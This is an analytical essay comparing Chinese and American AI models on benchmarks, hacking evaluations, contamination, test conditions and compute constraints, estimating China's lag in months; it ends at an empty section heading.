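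The gap on that index was also three points at the start of the year. Z.ai's GLM-5 then had 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 53 and GPT-5.2 had 51, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis has since cut its set of tests from ten to nine, so the ten-point rise on both sides is hard to interpret. The steady gap is some evidence that Chinese developers kept up through the first eight months of 2026, at least on the economically useful work that the index aims to cover. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter essay from August, treats this as a puzzle, since American companies have far greater resources and still could not widen their lead.

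Of the figures here, only Bloomberg Intelligence's show the gap clearly narrowing. It averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the 12 months before the summer, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, when GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding. ChinaTechNews quotes the analyst Robert Lea as saying that Kimi K3 showed Z.ai's success "was not a one-off". China Daily's figure of 3 per cent in October appears to continue the same series, since the newspaper also called it the lowest on record. However, a percentage gap can shrink simply because both sides approach full marks, so a fall from 12 per cent to 3 does not mean that the lag has fallen by three quarters.

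### The autumn of 2026

American companies then released a series of much stronger models. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro had held the record in April with just under 162. The record therefore rose by about 12 points in less than seven months, compared with the roughly eight points expected at the earlier pace of 14 a year. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the new score was above the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

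The best Chinese model was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index in August and 18 points behind in late November, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Tom's Hardware attributes the wider gap partly to better American models and partly to a change of method, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The two gaps cannot go into one series because the old and new scales do not match. Kimi K3 scored 60 in August and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in November, but Moonshot AI's newer flagship is very unlikely to have been that much weaker.

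A new American record does not immediately change the lag in months, so 80,000 Hours could still put the lag at six and a half months in December, after the frontier had jumped.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how large a difference in ability that lag now represents. In mid-May, six and a half months before the start of December, the best publicly available American model scored about 161 or 162 points. If the best Chinese models have just reached that level, they are 12 or 13 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In the spring, the comparable gap, between open-weight and closed models, averaged eight points. The score gap has grown by about half, even though the lag in months has stayed within its usual range.

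Chinese developers will need more than six and a half months to reach 174 points unless they speed up. Their best score rose by about 12 points a year from R1 in January 2025 to an assumed 161 in December 2026, and at that rate the remaining 12 or 13 points would take about a year. The 161 is inferred from the reported lag, so this estimate could be off by several months. In July, scaling01 also forecast that the lag would grow.

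## Is the gap the same for coding, mathematics, hacking and long tasks?

The overall lag of six to seven months is an average over very different abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, matched the best American models in competition mathematics but did far worse at hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting whole programs. CAISI compared it with three American models: GPT-5.5, released a day earlier; Claude Opus 4.6, from February; and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model at a similar price.

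| Test | Ability | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | yes | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | yes | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | yes | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | yes | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
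| FrontierScience | science problems | yes | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | yes | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs | no | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | no | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | yes | 32% (estimate) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

### Mathematics and science

The three mathematics tests contain 143 problems at an advanced high-school level. V4 Pro missed about five of them and GPT-5.5 about three. Two months later Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent on one of these tests, above the 95 per cent scored by Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. These tests are too easy to measure the lag in months, because a model that matches the newest models on them may also match much older ones.

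The science results are also close, although high scores make part of the difference hard to see. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, V4 Pro gave about twice as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, where scores are further from the maximum, V4 Pro scored about five points below GPT-5.5, with an error of about three points on each score, and slightly above Claude Opus 4.6.

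Chinese models do much worse at research mathematics. The hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark are in Tier 4. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, was the only Chinese open-weight model of its generation to solve any of them, and it solved one of 48.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored about 39 per cent in July 2026, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In Epoch AI's preliminary results, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Kimi K3 therefore lagged by more than seven months in research mathematics, compared with about five on the overall index.

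### Programming and abstract reasoning

The lag also varies within programming. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, and GPT-5.5 scores about the same on them, with 81 and 78 per cent. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 74 per cent on the first but only 44 on the second. SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench is not, which raises the suspicion that V4 Pro was trained on the public problems, or many like them.

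But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops just as steeply, from 73 to 41 per cent. PortBench seems to separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than SWE-bench Verified does, whichever country they come from. Its tasks are also larger, each covering a complete program instead of a single bug.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found that it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60 per cent, so on this kind of work it was more than four months behind.

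Kimi K3 was at the frontier in two other kinds of programming in July 2026. The Decoder reported that it was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's front-end coding ranking, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. scaling01 put it level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, consists of abstract puzzles that a model must solve from a few examples. V4 Pro solved 46 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 per cent, so V4 Pro was at least two and a half months behind, and probably more.

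### Tasks that take people hours

A model that answers hard questions well may still fail at long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can complete, based on the time it takes a human. It uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

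METR's log of updates, which runs to May 2026, mentions Chinese models on three dates, all in 2025:

- In March, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview and roughly level with the frontier of September 2024. R1 came out in January 2025, so its lag was about four months.
- In June, METR published preliminary tests of several DeepSeek and Qwen models. Its summary, which the aggregator PulseAugur carries, compares the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 to frontier models of late 2024. That is a lag of around half a year.
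- In November, METR added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's data to ask how many attempts a Chinese model needs to match the best American model of its time. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

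For most of the pairs in the post, two attempts were enough for the weaker model to match the stronger one on tasks that the stronger one solved half the time. To reach 50 per cent in two attempts, a model has to succeed about 29 per cent of the time on each. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which needed more than two attempts to match Claude Opus 4.5 on such tasks.

The formula makes the Chinese models look stronger than they are, because it treats every attempt as independent. But METR reports that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Retrying doesn't help with a task that a model always fails. Even when a retry succeeds, the user has to be able to tell which attempt worked.

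METR has published little on newer Chinese models, partly because its capacity is limited. Open-weight models also take extra preparation, since METR must find a company that runs the model reliably and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models. It left some out because they had been far from the frontier when released, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

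A new Chinese result would not settle the size of the gap, because METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in May. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

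More recent evidence on long tasks is better for Chinese models, but much of it comes from one developer, Moonshot AI. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first on SWE-Marathon and ProgramBench, according to Moonshot's own figures. scaling01 considers both among the more informative coding tests because their tasks are longer.

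Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, found the model comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, particularly on complex tasks with many steps. GPT-5.5 was then 12 weeks old and Claude Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old. thezvi objects that all of Kimi K3's benchmark results come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than its American rivals use in similar tests.

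### Hacking

Governments have tested hacking more closely than any other ability of Chinese models. The main study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months.

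In the first of the study's two parts, AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks and five attempts at each. The easiest 18 tasks require a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight require more than ten years of security experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

AISI matched V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a match somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to eight and a half months.

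In the second part, each model attempted a complete attack on a simulated company network. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI measured how many steps each model completed on average over ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than seven months, outside AISI's headline range.

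AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The models closest to GLM-5.2 on the separate tasks date from February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

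The effect of those jumps showed when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the newest American models rather than with an older model of equal ability. The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most severe level of attack on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

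On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route through it.

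The assessment gives no lag in months, but judging by CAISI's earlier run of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was probably at least three months behind. GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks older than Kimi K3, scored 41 per cent in that run. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored three points lower in the earlier run than in the joint test. The joint result is compatible with AISI's figure of four to seven months, and it shows how far ability at the frontier had risen during the lag.

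### What explains the differences?

Chinese models can trail by as much on public tests as on private ones. The two hacking benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, are both public, and the leading American models score about 1.8 times as high as the best Chinese model on the first and 2.4 times as high on the second. Keeping the tasks secret may still widen a gap, as PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit a pattern in which Chinese models do well on public tests and badly on private ones.

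Task length also explains some of the results. Both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were further behind on AISI's simulated network than on its separate tasks. But V4 Pro is also far behind on ARC-AGI-2's short puzzles. Kimi K3's results on long programming tasks are also evidence against a general weakness in long work, if its developer's figures can be trusted.

A third explanation is that Chinese developers concentrate on what customers pay for. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3, 24 test vision or tool use and eight test coding. scaling01 points out that none tests hacking, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 later did poorly on both ExploitBench and FrontierMath. However, a company may also leave out a test because the result was bad, and GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the explanation. Z.ai published no hacking results for it either, but CAISI found that it lagged less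 in hacking than overall, matching a February model in hacking and a December model overall. The Decoder suggests another cause for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking, that it may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests.

Most of V4 Pro's uneven record is what one would expect of any model with less general ability. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has a similar record. V4 Pro scores within three points of it on all five tests of science, software and hacking that both took, and three to seven points higher in competition mathematics. Lower ability hardly affects scores on tests where every model gets above 90 per cent, but it clearly lowers them on harder tests.

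A smaller number of exceptions are real. Chinese models are stronger than their general level in competition mathematics, web design and chip code, and Kimi K3 is weaker than its general level in research mathematics. thezvi judges Kimi K3 closer to the frontier in post-training, the later rounds that teach a model particular skills, than in pre-training, the first and largest stage. Extra post-training could improve a model on contest problems and web pages, where developers have plenty of examples to train it on, without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

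### Which abilities matter most for safety?

Safety decisions depend mainly on abilities that could cause large-scale harm or speed up AI development. Kimi K3's first place in web design is weak evidence about either kind of ability.

Hacking is the clearest case, but the average score may not be the right measure of it, because an attacker may need to succeed only once and can try again cheaply. AISI put the cost of one full run on the simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. If Kimi K3 really completes such an attack one time in ten, it would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. That figure is uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. In a real company, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

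A developer whose models can do AI research without supervision could catch up or pull ahead faster. Kimi K3's result on KernelBench suggests that Chinese models can already help with one part of that research about as well as American ones. METR's time horizons would be a broader guide, but the most recent Chinese model in its log came out in November 2025.

Biology is the least measured of the dangerous abilities. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so the results can't be used to estimate a lag.

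## Why do estimates range from near parity to nine months?

The estimates differ mainly because those near parity are percentages of a score, which don't measure time, and those in months come from different tests. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* contrasted Stanford University's finding that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage with David Sacks's estimate of a six- to nine-month lead. Stanford's gap converts to about five months, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

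### What the small percentages mean

Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, where users see two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top-rated American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's rating.

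That percentage has no clear meaning, because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Only differences between ratings predict how people will vote. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4 per cent. In both cases, Claude Opus 4.6 would win exactly as often as before.

The 39 points do have a meaning. Under the chess convention, the chance that a voter prefers the leader is

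1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

Users would therefore choose Claude Opus 4.6 in about 56 of 100 comparisons, excluding ties. That is a narrow advantage, but votes are an imprecise measure of ability. If both models answer an everyday question correctly, the vote depends on taste, and Stanford HAI notes that voters may favour longer answers or a particular style. Developers can also tune their models to do well on the site.

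The same ratings can be used to estimate the lag in months. The best American rating was 1,405 in February 2025 and rose 98 points over the next 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is equivalent to a lag of about five months. This is a rough estimate because the rate is based on only two dates, but it is close to most estimates that measure the lag directly in months.

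Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent figure comes from LiveBench, a benchmark scored out of 100. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the underlying scores as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A percentage gap makes sense here because these scores, unlike Arena's ratings, have a real zero, but its size depends on whether one counts marks earned or marks missed. DeepSeek's model earned about 3 per cent fewer marks than Anthropic's and missed about 14 per cent more (18.9 against 16.6).

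A gap of 2.3 points could represent very different lags, depending on how fast scores were rising. If the best LiveBench score had been rising by a point a month, DeepSeek would be a little over two months behind. At a quarter of a point a month, which is plausible near the top of a scale, it would be about nine months behind. Comparing only the two best models also leaves out how many others each country has near the top. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models were Chinese, though Robert Lea, the analyst responsible for the figure, cautioned that such rankings shift.

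### How the choice of tests changes the lag

Estimates in months can disagree just as much. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The lag was about eight months on CAISI's own benchmarks, so the choice of tests changed the estimate by about six months.

Both sets of scores can be accurate, because the gap varies even among CAISI's own nine tests. On the five in mathematics and science, V4 Pro scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, so an evaluator who used only those would have reported a lag of less than three months, much as DeepSeek's results imply. V4 Pro did clearly worse on the other four, which cover hacking, programming and abstract reasoning, and those results account for the longer estimate. These four tests are a more reliable measure of the distance to the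 frontier, because several of the mathematics and science tests are too easy for current models.

Such exhausted tests can make models look equal when they are not. On MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, Stanford HAI lists 15 models within about four points of each other. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 87.8 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.2's 87.4, but OpenAI's o1, which is a year older than GPT-5.2, beat both with 89.3. Epoch AI's score, which combines many benchmarks, puts GPT-5.2 about seven and a half points above the hosted version of the same Qwen model. At the recent pace of progress, that gap amounts to more than six months.

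Kimi K3's lag also depended on the index. scaling01 found that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. The index also does not account for the difficulty of each test. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

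scaling01 first estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index from its Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relationship between the two, and got 158.3. A calculation from the first individual test results then gave 155.5. The difference is worth nearly two and a half months of frontier progress. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, so chance may explain part of it, but it fits the view that Kimi K3 does better on the Artificial Analysis tests than its general ability would predict.

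### Contamination and selective reporting

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a public test without using the test itself. This teaches the model a real skill, but it will do worse on less familiar work than its score suggests.

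American developers also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects describes the practice as standard across the industry and reports that many companies buy training data for the tests on which they trail. Meta disputed accusations in 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Contamination therefore makes the Chinese lag look shorter only if it raises Chinese models' scores more than American ones.

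There is some evidence that it does. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because the open models' developers work harder to raise public scores. In the LessWrong analysis described earlier, the lag was four months longer on private tests than on public ones. Private tests are often newer and harder, so some of those four months may reflect differences in what the tests measure, which makes four months closer to an upper limit on the effect of contamination than to an estimate of it.

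Developers may also report scores that outsiders can't reproduce. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a mentoring programme for newcomers to AI safety research, compared 194 scores published by developers with independent results for the same models on the same benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both sides exaggerate equally, comparing their published scores gives about the right gap, but comparing a Chinese company's published scores with independent results for American models makes the gap look too small.

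Five points can matter a great deal in a comparison of percentages, since it is twice the gap on which Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent figure is based, but it matters less when the lead is measured in months. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of equally difficult tasks and its developer reports 55. That adds 35 points on CAISI's scale, where the American frontier has recently gained about 54 points a month, so the exaggeration is equivalent to less than three weeks of progress. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the same five points reflect a larger difference in ability, equivalent to a little under two months.

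But SPAR's comparison can't detect contamination, because an independent evaluator who gives a model the same public questions will get the same inflated score. The comparison also doesn't show whether companies leave out tests their models do badly on. So DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro could have contained only accurate scores and still made the model look six months more advanced than CAISI's tests did.

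SPAR also calculated the national gap in three ways from its data on 447 models and got results from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent. The same data can therefore support a claim of near parity or of a gap nearly five times as large.

### Can CAISI's estimate be trusted?

CAISI has published the longest recent estimate with a documented method, so its tests deserve the same scrutiny as DeepSeek's. Outsiders can't check all of them. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps the tasks secret, which protects them from contamination but also hides any mistakes. Mistakes are common even in public benchmarks. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine of them in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2 to 42 per cent.

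American companies could also, in principle, have seen PortBench's tasks when Chinese companies could not. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, but it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, which meant sending the questions to computers it doesn't control. There is no sign that any American company trained on the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly lower on PortBench than V4 Pro did.

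The other objection is that CAISI has a stake in the result. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls meant to slow Chinese AI. CAISI headed its 2025 announcement about DeepSeek with the words "Shortcomings and Risks" and listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged, although the number of people who use a model is weak evidence of its ability. Others have commercial or political reasons to favour a small gap. DeepSeek chose the tests that put it two months behind, and China Daily, a state newspaper, publicised the figure of 3 per cent.

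CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its tests before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests. CAISI has also published findings favourable to Chinese developers. It found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release.

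These replies are good but incomplete. CAISI had tested earlier DeepSeek models and could have guessed where the next one would be weak before seeing its results. GPQA-Diamond consists of short questions, so reproducing that score doesn't show that the set-up suits long tasks with tools. The strongest support for the replies comes from outside the government. Epoch AI's much larger set of benchmarks gives V4 Pro a lag of eight and a half months by the look-up method, and V4 Pro also does badly on ARC-AGI-2, which a private foundation wrote. Bias in CAISI's choice of tests is therefore unlikely to explain most of the eight months.

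CAISI's eight-month figure describes V4 Pro, which by Epoch AI's scores was not the best Chinese model even when it came out. The figure therefore probably overstates how far the best Chinese model lagged in April 2026, even if it is right for V4 Pro.

### Test conditions

How an evaluator runs a test affects the estimated lag less than which test they choose, at least in the cases someone has checked. UK AISI's hacking study is the best example. AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its separate tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks. The Chinese models still matched the same older American models, so the lag didn't change.

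Prompts can matter more on a single test, as Z.ai's prompt did for GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. But mathematics is only one part of CAISI's overall score, so the prompt probably changes the overall lag by only weeks. CAISI also reports that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, tools and token limits. If these lower both countries' scores equally, the lag stays the same. But comparing CAISI's score for a Chinese model with another organisation's score for an American one would make the lag look longer.

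Evaluators of open-weight models must also decide which version to run. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. Compression saves memory but can make a model slightly worse. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai seems to serve it to customers. The two reproduced scores suggest that compression did little harm, but small errors could still build up over a long task, which neither of those tests would reveal.

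Safeguards affect the comparison most in hacking. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it ran the American models without the separate filters that block dangerous requests, much as in the joint test of Kimi K3. This is the right way to compare the models' abilities, but it makes the lag longer than ordinary customers would find it. GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten ExploitBench tasks, so a would-be attacker may get more out of it than out of a stronger model that refuses.

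CAISI did not remove the refusals trained into either country's models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them, so the tests may slightly understate what Chinese models can do for a determined user. UK AISI's untuned set-up probably has a similar small effect. The known problems with test conditions tend to make the Chinese lag look longer than it is, but probably by weeks rather than months.

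### Open-weight models are not always Chinese

Estimates can differ by months when people treat Chinese models and open-weight models as one group. Epoch AI's long-run average lag is seven months for Chinese models, but only three for open-weight models up to October 2025.

Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI's open-weight estimate uses the generous rule, which shortened the estimated lag by two months in 2026. If the rule had a similar effect earlier, about two months of the difference remain, most likely because of American open-weight models. In August 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B brought the best open-weight rating on Arena to within seven points of the best closed one, while the strongest Chinese models were further behind. Using the open-weight lag as the Chinese lag in those years therefore makes China look closer than it was.

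By 2026, counting only open-weight models would instead have overstated the Chinese lag. In March, the best open-weight model on Arena, Z.ai's GLM-5, scored ten points below Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, whose weights are not public. At the leaders' pace of 7.5 points a month, that difference amounts to a little over a month.

Estimates can also differ because some Chinese developers announce a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for the end of the month, so measuring the lag to the date people could download the model would add about two weeks. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

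### What would unreleased models add?

The lag between the companies' best models, released or not, is

actual lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

where the holding time is the interval between having a model and releasing it. If both sides wait equally long, the public lag is correct.

The backward-looking lag depends on when an older American model reached the Chinese model's present level. A secret model far ahead of everything public increases the score gap but doesn't change that date. scaling01 makes this point about Mythos Preview, which was so far above Kimi K3 that including it left the backward-looking lag unchanged. Including it would matter a great deal for the forward-looking lag.

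Mythos Preview is also the only model with useful dates for both internal access and release. Anthropic's staff had a version of it six weeks before the company launched it in April as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be almost equally capable, was released on 9 June, three and a half months after the staff got access to Mythos Preview. If these intervals were typical of American companies, and Chinese companies released every model immediately, unreleased models would add between one and a half and three and a half months to the lag.

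Both assumptions could be wrong. Anthropic may have held Mythos Preview back for longer than usual because of its hacking ability, and scaling01 notes that nobody outside the companies knows when other models became available internally. Chinese companies also need time to test and prepare their models. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add another month, and ChinaTalk guesses that the whole difference is two months. Adding one to two months is reasonable, but that figure is based on one model and the judgement of two commentators.

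### Which errors are largest?

The table ranks the sources of disagreement by how much they could change an estimate. The sizes come from the cases above and would differ for other models.

| Source of disagreement | Effect on the Chinese lag | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | public tests and developers' own selections make it shorter | 3 to 6 months |
| Reading a percentage as a lag | makes it look close to zero | about 5 months |
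| Leaving out unreleased models | probably makes it shorter | 1 to 2 months, possibly more than 3 |
| Generous rule for catching up | makes it shorter | 2 months |
| Using open-weight models to stand for Chinese ones | shorter before 2025, slightly longer in 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Comparing a Chinese company's claims with independent American results | makes it shorter | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Test conditions | mostly make it longer | a few weeks |

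These errors can't simply be added together, because some overlap. For example, a developer's selection of public tests may already include the effect of contamination. But nearly all the large errors make the lag look shorter, so corrections change the lowest estimates more than the highest. Stanford's 2.7 per cent becomes about five months, whereas better test conditions for DeepSeek would probably take only a few weeks off CAISI's eight months. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, as Qian points out, so the dispute is about the size of the lag.

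## What holds Chinese developers back, and how do they catch up?

Chinese developers trail mainly because they have far less computing power than American ones, and they make up part of the difference by learning from the leaders' models and methods. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank cited by ChinaTalk, has estimated both effects. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months.

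### Chips and money

Developers need chips to train models, run them for customers and test new ideas. These tests take up most of the computing budget, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia may sell its H20 and H200 chips there, but not its more powerful Blackwell chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones did.

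IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how far these differences set Chinese companies back. If a 16-fold lead in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Chinese companies spend a quarter as much, which sets them back two doublings, or six and a half months. Paying 60 per cent more for computing power adds about another two months. By this estimate, a lack of money matters more than export controls, although the controls may also hold spending down, since companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them.

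Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute for Nvidia's. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) estimated that a developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200, and would use more energy and face harder engineering problems. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, falls even further short of Nvidia's Rubin R200. According to Tom's Hardware, the Huawei chip can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second and the Nvidia chip 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and moves data about a fifth as fast.

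Training a model on these chips can also bring problems that don't appear in their specifications. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model's release after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use.

### Restricted chips in Chinese models

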